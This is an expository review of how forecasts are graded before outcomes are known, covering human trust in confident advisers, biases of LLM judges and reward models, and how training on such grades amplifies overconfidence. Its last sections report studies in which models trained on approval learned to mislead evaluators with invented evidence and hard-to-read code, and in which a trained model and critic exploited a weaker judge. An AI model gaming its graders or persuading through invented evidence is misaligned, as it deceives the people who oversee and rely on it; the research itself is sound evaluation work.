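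Gaertig and Simmons conclude that advisers have no realistic incentive to be overconfident. Their studies show that an adviser gains nothing by replacing 57% with "will win", but they don't test replacing 65% with 90%. Price and Stone's results suggest that many advisers would gain from that change.

B explains the 65% with many hedges. Given the wording results, these will probably lower trust in B somewhat if they sound like "I am not sure, but". B could state the same 65% firmly and be just as accurate, so a grader who marks B down for hedging is partly grading B's way of speaking.

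The same researchers later tested whether people act on uncertain advice as well as approve of it. Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, report twelve studies with 17,615 participants, most of whom predicted points in upcoming basketball or football games or hits in upcoming baseball games. Participants made their own prediction and then saw one from a statistical model or a human adviser. Some saw only a best guess, such as 45 total points in a football game. Others saw the same best guess with a confidence interval, a range that the result should fall into with a stated probability, such as a 75% chance of between 30 and 60 points. In most studies, participants then chose which prediction to submit, and accurate predictions earned a bonus.

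The interval made people slightly more likely to follow the advice. Across the ten studies on sports, the average increase was about 3 percentage points. The increase appeared in nine of the ten and was statistically significant in five. Gaertig and Simmons suggest two explanations. An adviser who admits that the future is uncertain may seem more credible, and someone whose own guess lies outside the interval may take this as a sign that the guess is unreasonable.

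The effect of adding an interval did not depend on the quality of the advice. In one study, researchers gave some participants good advice and others random advice that was worse than the participants' own predictions. An interval can therefore make worthless advice slightly more persuasive. A grader who trusts visible uncertainty over bold claims is still rewarding something a poor forecaster can easily copy.

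### What changes when people can see the adviser's accuracy

Sah and colleagues tested whether feedback on accuracy weakens the effect of confidence. Participants saw photographs of people's heads and shoulders and estimated their weights by spreading probabilities over 14 ten-pound ranges. They earned lottery tickets under a rule similar to the Brier score. After each estimate, they received advice from a fictional adviser who had supposedly seen a full-body photograph, and could then revise their estimate.

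The researchers set the adviser's confidence and accuracy independently. Confident advisers were on average 95% sure of their chosen range, and unconfident ones 30% sure. Accurate advisers were right about all of the first five photographs, while inaccurate ones missed all five by two to four ranges.

In the first study, 184 participants learned the true weight after each of these photographs. They rated the credibility of confident, accurate advisers highest, at 4.00 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.67 for accurate advisers who sounded unsure. When participants could see that advisers were inaccurate, they rated the confident ones lower than the unsure ones, at 2.23 compared with 2.84.

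The second study had 377 participants and three conditions. Some received free feedback on the adviser's accuracy, some received none, and some could buy it for one lottery ticket per photograph. The table shows how far participants moved towards the advice, from 0 (ignored it) to 1 (adopted it completely).

| Feedback on accuracy | Confident adviser | Unconfident adviser | Accurate adviser | Inaccurate adviser |
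|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.79 |

With free feedback, participants mainly followed the accurate advisers, and the difference between confident and unconfident advisers could be chance. Without feedback, participants could not tell which advisers were accurate, so only confidence made a difference. They also rated confident advisers as somewhat more credible than unconfident ones (3.54 against 3.20). Confident advisers whom participants knew to be accurate scored much higher, at 4.41, so people did not treat confidence as full proof of accuracy when they rated an adviser. However, they moved about as far towards a confident adviser's advice whether or not they knew the adviser was accurate.

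Confident advisers were still more persuasive when participants could buy feedback, at 0.77 against 0.54 for unconfident ones. Only 44% of participants bought any, and they were less likely to check confident advisers, who most needed checking: 35% of those with a confident adviser bought feedback at least once, compared with 53% of those with an unconfident one. Among participants who never bought feedback, the persuasiveness figures were 0.83 and 0.42, while among those who did, the gap disappeared. The buyers had chosen to check, so they may have been more careful to begin with.

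Accuracy was unusually easy to see in these experiments, because an adviser was either right or wrong five times in a row. A and B are much harder to tell apart. Suppose both forecast a series of independent events, each with a true chance of 65%, and A always says 90% while B always says 65%. A has the better average Brier score whenever more than 77.5% of the events happen, which has a 43% chance with five events and a 12% chance with twenty. A grader who sees only five outcomes will often conclude that A's confidence was justified.

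People can also put far too much weight on a single outcome. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, asked 258 people to imagine following a financial adviser's forecast for one stock. The adviser called a large rise "likely" or "unlikely", or gave it a chance of about 70% or 20%. After learning what the stock did, participants rated the adviser's accuracy, the credit or blame the adviser deserved, and how much they would trust the adviser in future. These ratings, combined into a credibility score, averaged 6.97 when the stock moved in the expected direction and 3.92 when it did not, even though one failed 70% forecast is only weak evidence against an adviser.

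Collins and Mandel deliberately collected no ratings before the outcome. They questioned whether people who had read only a short scenario knew enough to judge credibility, and thought their answers might be unreliable. This is a fair objection to experiments with fictional advisers. It applies equally to an interim grade of a forecaster the grader knows nothing about, although in that case somebody may act on the grade.

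### Why added detail makes a forecast more convincing

A's other advantage is a vivid story. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested the effect of such stories on professional forecasters in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations during the following year. Another group estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. The second group gave higher estimates.

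This cannot be right, because every future in which both events happen is also a future in which relations end. If *E* is the event and *D* is the added detail, then

P(*E* and *D*) = P(*E*) × P(*D* given *E*)

The last term is at most 1, so the detailed version can never be more likely than *E* alone. Judging it more likely is an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. The detail makes the forecast more convincing because it supplies a cause. Many people find it hard to imagine why two superpowers would suddenly cut off relations, but an invasion is an obvious reason.

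Each forecaster saw only one version, so a common objection to conjunction experiments does not apply to this result. The objection is that people who see both statements may take the shorter one to mean "relations end *without* an invasion". Interim graders also often read a single detailed rationale, with no simpler version beside it to reveal the problem.

Suppose A's story about the parliamentary bill goes like this. The opposition leader will resign in April, which has a 50% chance. If that happens, there is an 80% chance that the successor will support the bill. If both happen, there is a 95% chance that parliament will pass it by June. Each step sounds reasonable, but the chance of the whole story is

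0.50 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.38

The bill can still have a 65% chance of passing, because the other ways it can pass account for the remaining 27 percentage points. A's story is a mistake only if A or the reader uses it to set the probability. Someone who has followed the story to its end is imagining that the leader has resigned and the successor supports the bill. In that case the bill has a 95% chance, so A's 90% seems cautious.

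Including an established fact in a rationale doesn't make the forecaster's story less likely. If a leader has already resigned, mentioning it adds no uncertain step and may be good evidence that a bill will pass. But if the rationale only predicts the resignation, that is one more thing that has to happen for the story to come true. A grader can separate the two by marking which statements in a rationale are established and which are forecasts.

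Longer explanations can also increase trust when they contain no story about the future. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues asked participants to read a language model's answers to factual questions, along with its explanations, and estimate how likely each answer was to be correct. Participants generally overestimated the model's accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate.

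The tournament raters also favored long rationales, but in the tournament, length was at least a sign of a diligent forecaster. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations raised participants' confidence even though length was not such a sign. Participants judged the model more accurately when the researchers reworded its explanations to match its internal estimate of how likely the answer was to be correct. The questions already had known answers, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about forecasts.

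### Which experiments resemble interim grading

A grader who has one unresolved forecast and no information about its author is in much the same position as participants in the no-feedback condition of Sah and colleagues, and so will probably be swayed by confidence and have little ability to detect accuracy. The 2018 studies by Gaertig and Simmons also fit this case, because participants rated advice from strangers before the games. These studies suggest that a forecaster can give a probability instead of a flat prediction without losing trust, but may lose trust by saying "I am not sure".

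A client who chooses between several advisers is closer to the students in Price and Stone's experiments and the buyers in Radzevick and Moore's. The client compares the advisers' confidence, so an honest 65% may lose to a rival's 90%. Judging each forecast separately might reduce the pressure to sound confident, as it did when buyers had only one adviser. But the client would also lose the chance to compare a detailed story with a simpler forecast that could show it to be unlikely.

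If the forecaster has a record on earlier questions, graders are in the free-feedback condition when the organiser shows it to them and in the paid-feedback condition when they have to look it up. Most graders probably won't look it up, especially when the forecaster sounds sure. Showing the record next to the forecast is better, provided it covers enough questions to separate skill from luck.

Most of these experiments used students or online participants, who had little practice and no rubric. Trained graders may do better, but even experienced forecasters can be swayed by a good story. The people who judged the Polish scenario more likely than a break in relations alone were mostly professional analysts.

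## How language models grade forecasts and their rationales

Paying people to read thousands of rationales is expensive, so developers increasingly use language models to evaluate text instead. Researchers have tested these graders mostly on factual questions and everyday reasoning, and much of what this section says about forecasts is inferred from those tests.

### Prompted judges and reward models

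A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model that receives written instructions, the question, the forecast and a rubric, and returns a score, often with its reasoning. Before the outcome is known, it has only the text of the forecast, what it learned in training about similar events, and perhaps a search tool for current news. It can also estimate the probability itself and compare its estimate with the forecaster's.

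A reward model doesn't write anything. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) describes it as typically a language model whose text output developers have replaced with a single score. They train it on pairs of responses to the same request, each with a label showing which response someone preferred. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, give the usual penalty that training tries to reduce for each pair:

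penalty = −log σ(*R*(preferred) − *R*(rejected))

Here *R* is the reward model's score, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person would prefer the first response. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. The penalty shrinks as the preferred response's score rises relative to the other's.

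This formula doesn't depend on whether a response is true. If the people who labelled the pairs preferred adviser A's vivid 90% forecast to adviser B's hedged 65% forecast, training would raise the scores of forecasts like A's. The score is also not a probability that the forecast is right, since adding ten points to every response's score would leave all the penalties unchanged.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, tested eleven prompted judges and seven models that output only a score, and found biases in both groups that varied a lot from model to model. They call a judge biased when an irrelevant feature, such as an assertive tone, changes the score of a response whose quality stays the same. A judge that marks A up for writing "undoubtedly" is biased in this sense. Overestimating the bill's chances would instead be an error, their term for misjudging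 the quality itself.

A forecast's probability is part of the answer, so changing 65% to 90% makes it a different forecast, while changing "possibly" to "undoubtedly" in the rationale changes only the style. Tests of confident wording therefore provide evidence about how graders respond to the wording of a rationale, but much weaker evidence about how they respond to the probability.

### How an argument changes the rating of an answer

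A judge's estimate may change after it reads the forecaster's argument. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in people and language models, using common-sense questions instead of forecasts. They took 100 multiple-choice questions, half about social situations and half about general everyday knowledge, and kept the correct answer and one randomly chosen wrong answer for each. One question asked where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the correct answer was the bedroom.

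GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote an argument for and an argument against each answer. The argument for the bedroom was that it is private and quiet, and the argument against was that many people share theirs. Neither argument adds evidence about the person in the question.

People and models then rated how plausible each answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). Five people rated each answer with the argument for it, five with the argument against it, and five with both, giving 3,000 ratings. An earlier study provided 1,000 ratings for comparison from people who saw no argument. Seventeen models, eight from OpenAI and nine from other developers, rated the answers under all four conditions. The table shows the average change from the rating without an argument, first for the social questions and then for the general ones.

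| Argument shown | Answer | People | OpenAI models | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For | Correct | −0.26, −0.44 | +0.26, +0.25 | +0.42, +0.31 |
| For | Wrong | +0.47, +0.45 | +0.88, +1.03 | +0.82, +0.92 |
| Against | Correct | −1.39, −1.08 | −1.70, −1.74 | −1.09, −1.21 |
| Against | Wrong | −0.49, −0.45 | −0.74, −0.76 | −0.45, −0.47 |
| Both | Correct | −0.75, −0.65 | −0.60, −0.54 | −0.32, −0.36 |
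| Both | Wrong | +0.05, −0.17 | +0.16, +0.25 | +0.22, +0.30 |

People rated correct answers lower after reading an argument for them, while the models rated them higher. Palta and colleagues suggest that people expect others to say no more than they need to, so arguing that an obvious answer is "plausible" makes it seem less certain. Some of the fall in people's ratings may have another cause, because the ratings without an argument came from the earlier study. The overall shift in people's ratings after supporting arguments was clear on the general questions (p = 0.001) but could be chance on the social questions (p = 0.069).

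A grader has to tell good answers from bad ones, so the gap between their ratings matters more than either rating. OpenAI's models rated correct answers to the general questions 2.06 points above wrong ones when no argument was given, but only 1.28 points above when the answers came with supporting arguments. The gap also narrowed for people and for the other models on both sets of questions, by between 36% and 49%. For the models, part of this is a ceiling effect, since an answer rated above 4 has little room to rise. But an interim grader faces much the same problem, because nearly every forecast, good or bad, comes with an argument in its favour.

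Adding the opposing argument mostly didn't restore the gap. The gap was clearly wider than with the supporting argument alone only for people answering the general questions. A judge that reads both sides may therefore be no better at telling a strong forecast from a weak one.

OpenAI's models were especially sensitive to arguments against an answer. Palta and colleagues suspect that these models favour text by GPT-4o, which would be a problem when a model grades forecasts by a related model. But arguments for correct answers raised the other models' ratings more than those of OpenAI's models, which fits this explanation less well.

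An argument's length had almost no relationship with how far participants' ratings moved, whereas ACE raters gave much higher marks to long rationales. These results are compatible because the ACE raters marked the rationale, while the participants here rated the answer. GPT-4o's arguments also probably varied less in length than the forecasters' tips did.

Forecasting differs from judging commonsense plausibility because a forecaster's rationale may contain facts that the judge did not have, in which case the judge should change its estimate. But the judge can change it too much. Suppose the judge starts with the correct estimate of 65% for the parliamentary bill and penalises each adviser by the squared distance from its own estimate. A's penalty is (0.90 − 0.65)² = 0.0625 and B's is zero. If A's story raises the judge's estimate to 80%, A's penalty falls to 0.01 and B's rises to 0.0225,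 so A gets the better grade. The ranking reverses once the judge's estimate passes 77.5%, halfway between the two forecasts.

### Confident and hedged language

Reward models have favoured responses that stated higher confidence, even when nothing else differed. Leng and colleagues took a standard dataset of paired responses, one better and one worse, and added a confidence score to each response. High scores were random numbers from 7 to 10, and low scores were from 0 to 3. When they compared two copies of the same response with different scores, every reward model they tested tended to rate the more confident copy higher, whether the response was good or bad. When they gave the worse response high confidence and the better one low confidence, the models rated the worse response higher much more often than before. Removing the instructions that explained the confidence scale weakened the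 preference but did not eliminate it.

A reward model should reward high confidence only when the response is right. Leng and colleagues retrained reward models to favour high confidence in preferred responses and low confidence in rejected ones, and the retrained models began to favour less confident versions of bad responses. This method needs a label showing which response is better, and for an unresolved forecast that label would be another grade given before the outcome is known. The method also teaches the model only to distinguish high confidence from low, which is not enough to choose between 65% and 90%.

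Prompted judges of the same period penalised hedging. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) presents EMBER, a test that adds phrases such as "I'm not sure" or "very confidently" to answers without changing their content. Five judges from OpenAI and Meta were given the correct answers to factual questions and marked other answers as right or wrong. GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of one set of correct answers in plain wording but only 73.7% of the same answers with hedges. A small Llama model's rate fell from 95.0% to 47.8%. GPT-4-turbo was an exception, with its rate rising slightly from 86.5% to 88.5%.

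In another part of EMBER, the judges had no correct answer to consult and chose between a right and a wrong response:

| Right response | Wrong response | GPT-4o chose the right one | Small Llama model chose the right one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | 93.3% | 77.0% |
| Hedged | Plain | 88.3% | 46.8% |
| Hedged | Emphatic | 90.3% | 52.2% |

The judges did slightly better when the wrong response was emphatic than when it was plain. They favored plain statements over emphatic ones, and hedged statements least. People in Gaertig and Simmons's experiments, by contrast, gave better ratings to advice that began "I am very confident that". With a judge like those in EMBER, B would do best to state the 65% plainly, and A would gain nothing by adding "undoubtedly".

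Hedging can also reverse a comparison between two forecasters. The same researchers had a larger Llama model compare responses from a stronger and a weaker OpenAI model. In each pair, both, one or neither of the responses might be correct. The stronger model won 58.6% of the comparisons. After the researchers added hedges to its responses, it won 22.8%.

People did much better on a sample of EMBER's factual questions. Three groups of three people each judged 100 answers, and their accuracy was 87.3% for both plain and emphatic answers and 87.0% for hedged ones. This shows that people can ignore hedges when they have the correct answers to check against, as these judges did. It doesn't conflict with the experiments in which people trusted confident advisers.

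*I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) found that language models still penalised hedging when there was no answer key. The models scored answers from job interviews, and every model gave hedged answers lower scores than confident ones, with averages of 2.610 and 3.276 respectively. The researchers tried three ways to reduce the difference. Some models improved considerably, while others stayed as biased as before or became more biased.

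### Newer judges and false authority

More recent models look much better at ignoring confident wording, at least on factual questions. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave three models pairs of answers and made the wrong one more attractive. In the confidence test, the wrong answer might begin "It is definitively established that" and the right one "It is possible that". In other tests, the wrong answer had professional formatting, or invented citations and scholarly jargon. The table shows how often each model still chose the right answer from 500 pairs.

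| Advantage of the wrong answer | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident wording | 99.0% | 92.4% | 92.8% |
| Professional formatting | 97.6% | 95.2% | 91.2% |
| Invented citations | 78.8% | 71.2% | 51.0% |
| Invented citations, after a warning | 90.6% | 82.8% | 74.8% |

Gemma did little better than chance against invented citations. Lack of knowledge can't be the main reason, because Gemma got 92.8% of the questions right in the confidence test, which drew on the same collection. The ACE raters had a similar weakness for news articles and quotations, although most of the tournament's sources were presumably real.

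Adding a warning about false authority to the judge's instructions helped all three models. Asking the judge to review its first decision for this bias helped less. Claude Opus 4.6 initially chose 106 wrong answers with invented citations. The warning corrected 62 of them, and the review corrected 28. In its reviews, the model typically recognised that the citation was invented and the claim was false, but still concluded that its decision had been unbiased.

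Tools for checking evidence may not solve this problem. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes a judge that had to decide whether an AI system had moved a database correctly. The judge confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived and scored the work 0.99, but when it also received a false verdict attributed to an expert, it gave 0.70 and failed the work. This is a single illustrated case, but a forecast grader with a search engine could similarly confirm every fact in a rationale and still give too much weight to a quoted expert's opinion.

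The results for confident wording may not apply to forecasts. The questions in Yin and colleagues' test had settled answers, and a model that can recall the right answer has little need to use tone as a clue. An unresolved forecast has no answer to recall. The 2025 interview test also had no settled answers, and confident wording made a clear difference there. These studies don't show how much of the improvement in 2026 would hold for questions about the future.

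### The closest tests on forecasts

No published study appears to have had a language model grade the same unresolved forecasts with and without their rationales. The closest work comes from Prophet Arena, a benchmark in which language models forecast events from prediction markets. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, gave every forecasting model the same news and market prices, and each returned a probability and a short rationale. They scored the probabilities against the outcomes and separately had a language model grade the reasoning from 1 to 5 on five aspects:

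| Aspect | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of sources | 3.69 | 3.57 | 3.40 | 3.53 | 2.97 |
| Extracting evidence | 3.66 | 3.66 | 3.51 | 3.47 | 2.88 |
| Combining the evidence | 4.14 | 3.19 | 3.33 | 2.93 | 2.29 |
| Fit between reasoning and probability | 3.97 | 3.67 | 3.48 | 3.39 | 2.37 |
| Recognising uncertainty | 3.94 | 3.74 | 3.66 | 3.75 | 2.87 |
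| Average | 3.88 | 3.57 | 3.48 | 3.41 | 2.68 |

Human raters used the same rubric on 170 of the forecasts, and their average scores were within half a point of the grading model's on every aspect. That is close enough to separate GPT-5 from Llama 4 Scout, but not to rank the three models in the middle, which are only 0.16 apart. Agreement with people is also a weak check on whether the grades track accuracy, because the ACE raters' marks tracked accuracy so little.

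GPT-5 had the best reasoning grades and forecast better than the other four models. However, a more capable model could plausibly produce both better forecasts and better-looking reasoning, and five models are too few to show that the grades identify good forecasts. Researchers would have to test this by comparing grades with outcomes for individual forecasts, as Karvetski and colleagues did with the markers their language model scored.

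### The case for model graders

A model can apply one rubric to every rationale without getting tired or changing its standards, which is the strongest practical argument for using one. The human raters in ACE also had a checklist, but pairs of them agreed only slightly more often than they would have by chance. The organiser also doesn't have to reward a model with reputation or pay, and can regrade every rationale after changing the rubric.

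Models are not perfectly consistent, though. Yin and colleagues showed their three judges pairs of chatbot responses in both orders, and the judges gave the same verdict in only 80% to 87% of cases. An organiser can avoid the effect of order by having the model grade each forecast separately, or reduce it by averaging over both orders. Small differences may remain, since a model can give different answers to the same prompt even on its most predictable setting.

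Consistency is also a drawback when the grader is wrong. Averaging ratings from eleven people cancels out some of their individual biases, but eleven runs of the same model share the same biases, so their average may look very precise and still favour invented citations every time. *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (Li, Ganti and colleagues, 2025) recommends using several different models and reporting each one's results, because the judges in that study often differed.

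Their study also supports replacing an overall mark with narrow questions. They scored explanations of maths and logic problems on twelve attributes, including correctness, completeness, repetition and accuracy of the calculations, then tested which attributes best predicted the explanations people preferred. Correctness was among the best predictors, but so was plausibility, which they define as whether an explanation sounds right regardless of truth. When GPT-4o scored the attributes, plausibility was the best predictor in both sets of problems.

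Marking these attributes separately, instead of combining them into one overall mark, lets an organiser ignore plausibility and keep the rest. Separate marks can also reveal weaknesses that a good general impression hides. In one of the collections, GPT-4 did worse than the older GPT-3.5-turbo on arithmetic and on avoiding contradictions, although both were among the three strongest models overall.

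The Prophet Arena grades are some evidence that a model can judge such questions separately. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash received identical marks for extracting evidence but differed by 0.95 for combining it, which would be unlikely if the judge had repeated one overall mark five times for each rationale. But neither study tested whether asking narrow questions makes grades less susceptible to persuasive writing. Palta and colleagues asked one narrow question, how plausible an answer was, and the arguments still changed the ratings.

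Narrow questions probably work best when the judge can check the answer in the text or in a source. For example, the judge can check whether a rationale gives a base rate and whether the article it cites exists. To decide whether the evidence justifies 90%, however, the judge has to make its own forecast, which A's story could influence.

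## How selection and training on interim grades produce overconfident advisers

A grader's slight preference for confident forecasts does little harm in a single grade. The harm grows when people use the grades to choose advisers or train a model, because the grades then affect which forecasts get written. This is an example of Goodhart's law: a measure that tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once people or training methods optimise for it.

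### How a slight preference grows

Suppose 20% of the forecasts a model drafts are overconfident and the rest are calibrated. Suppose also that a grader prefers an overconfident draft to a calibrated one only 55% of the time. On the scale that reward models use, the overconfident draft then scores ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.20 points higher.

Developers usually train a model to earn high scores while penalising it for moving too far from its starting version. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the ideal result of this training:

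new probability of a draft ∝ old probability × e^(*β* × score)

Here *β* is the pressure to score well. If every overconfident draft leads by 0.20 points, each one-unit increase in *β* multiplies the odds of an overconfident draft by 55/45.

| Pressure *β* | Share of overconfident drafts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 93% |

The grader's preference stays at 55 to 45 throughout, but the model ends up writing almost nothing else.

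Shapira and colleagues studied sycophancy, or agreeing with a user's false beliefs, but their theorem covers any measurable feature of a response. When training pushes only lightly toward higher scores, the average level of a feature changes by about *β* times its covariance with the score among the model's original drafts. Training therefore amplifies features that already go along with high scores, but it can't amplify a feature that none of the drafts have.

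Strong pressure can also reverse the effect of light pressure. If overconfident drafts score worse on average but a few score extremely well, those few come to dominate as *β* rises. A grader who usually marks down overconfidence but gives an occasional brilliant story a very high score could still produce a model that writes such stories.

Clients can also produce overconfident advisers through hiring alone. Advisers who get hired write more forecasts, and their rivals have a reason to copy them. In the experiments where advisers competed to sell their advice, competition made them more overconfident.

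Rewarding advisers for a feature of their rationales can weaken its link with accuracy. People who wrote longer rationales in the ACE tournament were somewhat better forecasters, probably because they had done more work. Suppose that diligent advisers write 200 words, careless ones write 50, and clients begin to hire by length. The careless advisers can learn to write 200 words without doing any more research. Once they do, clients can no longer use length to tell who is diligent.

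### Picking the best-rated of 16 rationales

Selection changes what a client gets even if no adviser adapts. Suppose a client collects 16 rationales and takes the one with the highest average rating. If ratings follow a normal distribution, the highest of 16 is on average about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The expected gain in any other feature is 1.77 times its correlation with ratings, and the ACE ratings supply the correlations:

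| Feature | Correlation with rating | Expected gain, in standard deviations | Chance that the chosen rationale is above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length (square root of word count) | 0.62 | 1.10 | about 90% |
| Accuracy of the forecast | 0.07 | 0.12 | about 55% |

The client almost always gets a longer rationale than average but has little better than an even chance of a more accurate forecast.

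The calculation assumes that the 16 rationales are independent draws from a population like the rated ACE tips, and that ratings, length and accuracy are jointly normal, so length and accuracy each rise linearly with the rating. That is doubtful for accuracy, which in ACE improved with ratings only within the lowest-rated third. The best of 16 comes from the top third more than 99% of the time, so most of the gain in accuracy comes from avoiding the worst rationales, which a much less selective client could also do. If the client picked the best of 100 instead, the expected gain in length would rise to 1.56 standard deviations, but accuracy might not improve further.

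This kind of selection wastes effort more than it does harm, because the chosen forecast is still slightly better than one picked at random. It also wouldn't make the advisers much more confident, because the ACE raters did not see the probabilities and gave almost no weight to extreme confidence in the text. Choosing by their marks would therefore neither favour overconfident forecasters nor weed them out. Grades can produce overconfidence only if the grader sees the probability, or words that reveal it, and rewards higher probabilities.

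### How a bonus for confidence changes the report

Suppose a grader gives the mark

−*w*(*p* − *q*)² + *L*(*p* − 0.5)

where *q* is the true chance of an event that is more likely than not, and *p* is the adviser's report. The first term penalises inaccuracy with weight *w*, and the second is a bonus *L* for confidence. This grader is unrealistically good, because it knows the true chance. Its only fault is that it likes high numbers.

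The mark is highest where its slope, −2*w*(*p* − *q*) + *L*, is zero, so the best report is

*p* = *q* + *L*/(2*w*)

or 100% if this comes to more than 100%. With *w* = 1 and *L* = 0.3, the adviser gains by adding 15 percentage points, and an event with a true chance of 65% becomes an 80% forecast.

| Report | Accuracy penalty | Confidence bonus | Mark | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
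| 65% (adviser B) | 0 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.2275 |
| 80% | −0.0225 | 0.090 | 0.0675 | 0.25 |
| 90% (adviser A) | −0.0625 | 0.120 | 0.0575 | 0.29 |
| 100% | −0.1225 | 0.150 | 0.0275 | 0.35 |

Reporting 80% worsens the expected Brier score by 0.0225, which makes the forecast no better than answering 50%. The bonus has therefore removed all the benefit of what the adviser knew about the event. A's 90% also gets a better grade than B's honest 65%, even though it is higher than the report this grader would grade best.

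An adviser doesn't have to exaggerate on purpose for this to happen. Suppose a model's reports for this event start out scattered around 65% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Applying the formula from Shapira and colleagues to this grader's marks gives the following results:

| Pressure *β* | Average report | Standard deviation, in points | Average mark | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
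| 0 | 65.0% | 10.0 | 0.035 | 0.2375 |
| 14 | 68.3% | 8.8 | 0.046 | 0.2364 |
| 40 | 71.7% | 7.5 | 0.055 | 0.2375 |
| 100 | 75.0% | 5.8 | 0.062 | 0.2408 |
| Unlimited | 80.0% | 0 | 0.0675 | 0.25 |

At first the forecasts become slightly more accurate, because the penalty for inaccuracy reduces their scatter. Then the bias grows faster than the scatter shrinks, and accuracy falls while the mark continues to rise, so a developer who watches only the mark would think the forecasts were still improving.

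Scoring some of the forecasts on outcomes reduces the exaggeration. If a share *r* of forecasts gets a Brier score instead of the grader's mark, and the adviser can't tell in advance which ones, the best report exceeds the true chance by

(1 − *r*)*L* / (2[*r* + (1 − *r*)*w*])

With *L* still at 0.3, the results for a true chance of 65% are:

| Share scored on outcomes | Report if *w* = 1 | Report if *w* = 0 |
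|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 72.5% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 66.5% | 66.7% |

When *w* = 1, scoring half of the forecasts against outcomes halves the exaggeration and cuts the amount it adds to the expected Brier score to a quarter, from 0.0225 to about 0.0056. When *w* = 0, the grader rewards confidence and ignores accuracy, so the adviser would claim certainty if no forecasts were scored against outcomes. Scoring half of them lowers the report to 80%, but scoring 30% or fewer would leave it at 100%. A small sample of resolved questions is therefore enough to limit exaggeration under a mostly good grader, but not under one that responds only to style.

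Nobody appears to have measured *L* for real graders of forecasts, so 0.3 is only an illustration. There is evidence that the shape of a reward affects how confident a trained model becomes. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compared a range of rewards for models that answer questions and state their confidence. Rewards near one end of the range tended to make models overconfident, while those near the other end tended to make them underconfident. Models trained with poorly designed rewards were also less accurate than models trained for accuracy alone, mainly on the harder questions.

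Grading after the outcome is known can still produce overconfidence if the reward ignores the stated probability. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) examines the usual method of training models to reason, which gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer earns 0 whether the model was 55% or 99% sure of it, so the model has no incentive to state its confidence honestly. On unfamiliar tasks, this method substantially worsened calibration, while adding a reward for calibration improved it.

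### Models that learned to persuade

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is an early test of what happens to human graders when a model trains on their approval. In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, a model learns to write responses that people, or a reward model imitating them, rate highly. The study used two small models of the time. One chose between two answers to questions about long passages and argued for its choice, and the other wrote computer programs.

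During training, reward models that imitated human judgments scored the question-answering model's answers. The researchers had noticed in a pilot that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest. After training, 35 freelancers had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage in front of them, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program.

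| Task | Source of training score | Change in human approval, in points | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Judgments of similar answers | +6.0 | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions | Votes on general chatbot responses | +9.4 | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs | Two simplest tests | +14.3 | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The outputs barely became more correct in any of the three cases. Before training, the first model's arguments for wrong answers were often self-contradictory or included irrelevant, invented evidence. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing, including statistics that made one evaluator agree with a wrong answer. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. Evaluators spent at least as much time on the trained models' outputs, so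 they weren't being lazier.

When Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness, the models became correct more often, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed training score caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself. The evaluators could consult the passage or run the program, but someone grading an unresolved forecast can't look up the answer, however much time they have.

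Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with a stronger model and a language model as the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, they trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on maths problems. A weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, rewarded its answers without seeing the correct ones. The two models began with similar ability, but the trained model soon overtook the judge. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while its reward kept rising, and the judge's verdicts became less and less reliable.

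The timing matters because a developer without correct answers cannot tell when accuracy has peaked. The same is true when training a forecaster, until enough questions resolve.

Kenton and colleagues reduced the problem by training a critic to argue against each solution before the judge decided. Peak accuracy rose to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% when they trained on the correct answers, and stayed high for much longer. But in early trials the critic also learned to exploit the judge. The judge favoured long text, so the critic wrote longer and longer arguments and won on almost every problem until the researchers limited it to 150 words. An opposing argument can therefore make grades more reliable during training, but it can also mislead the grader.

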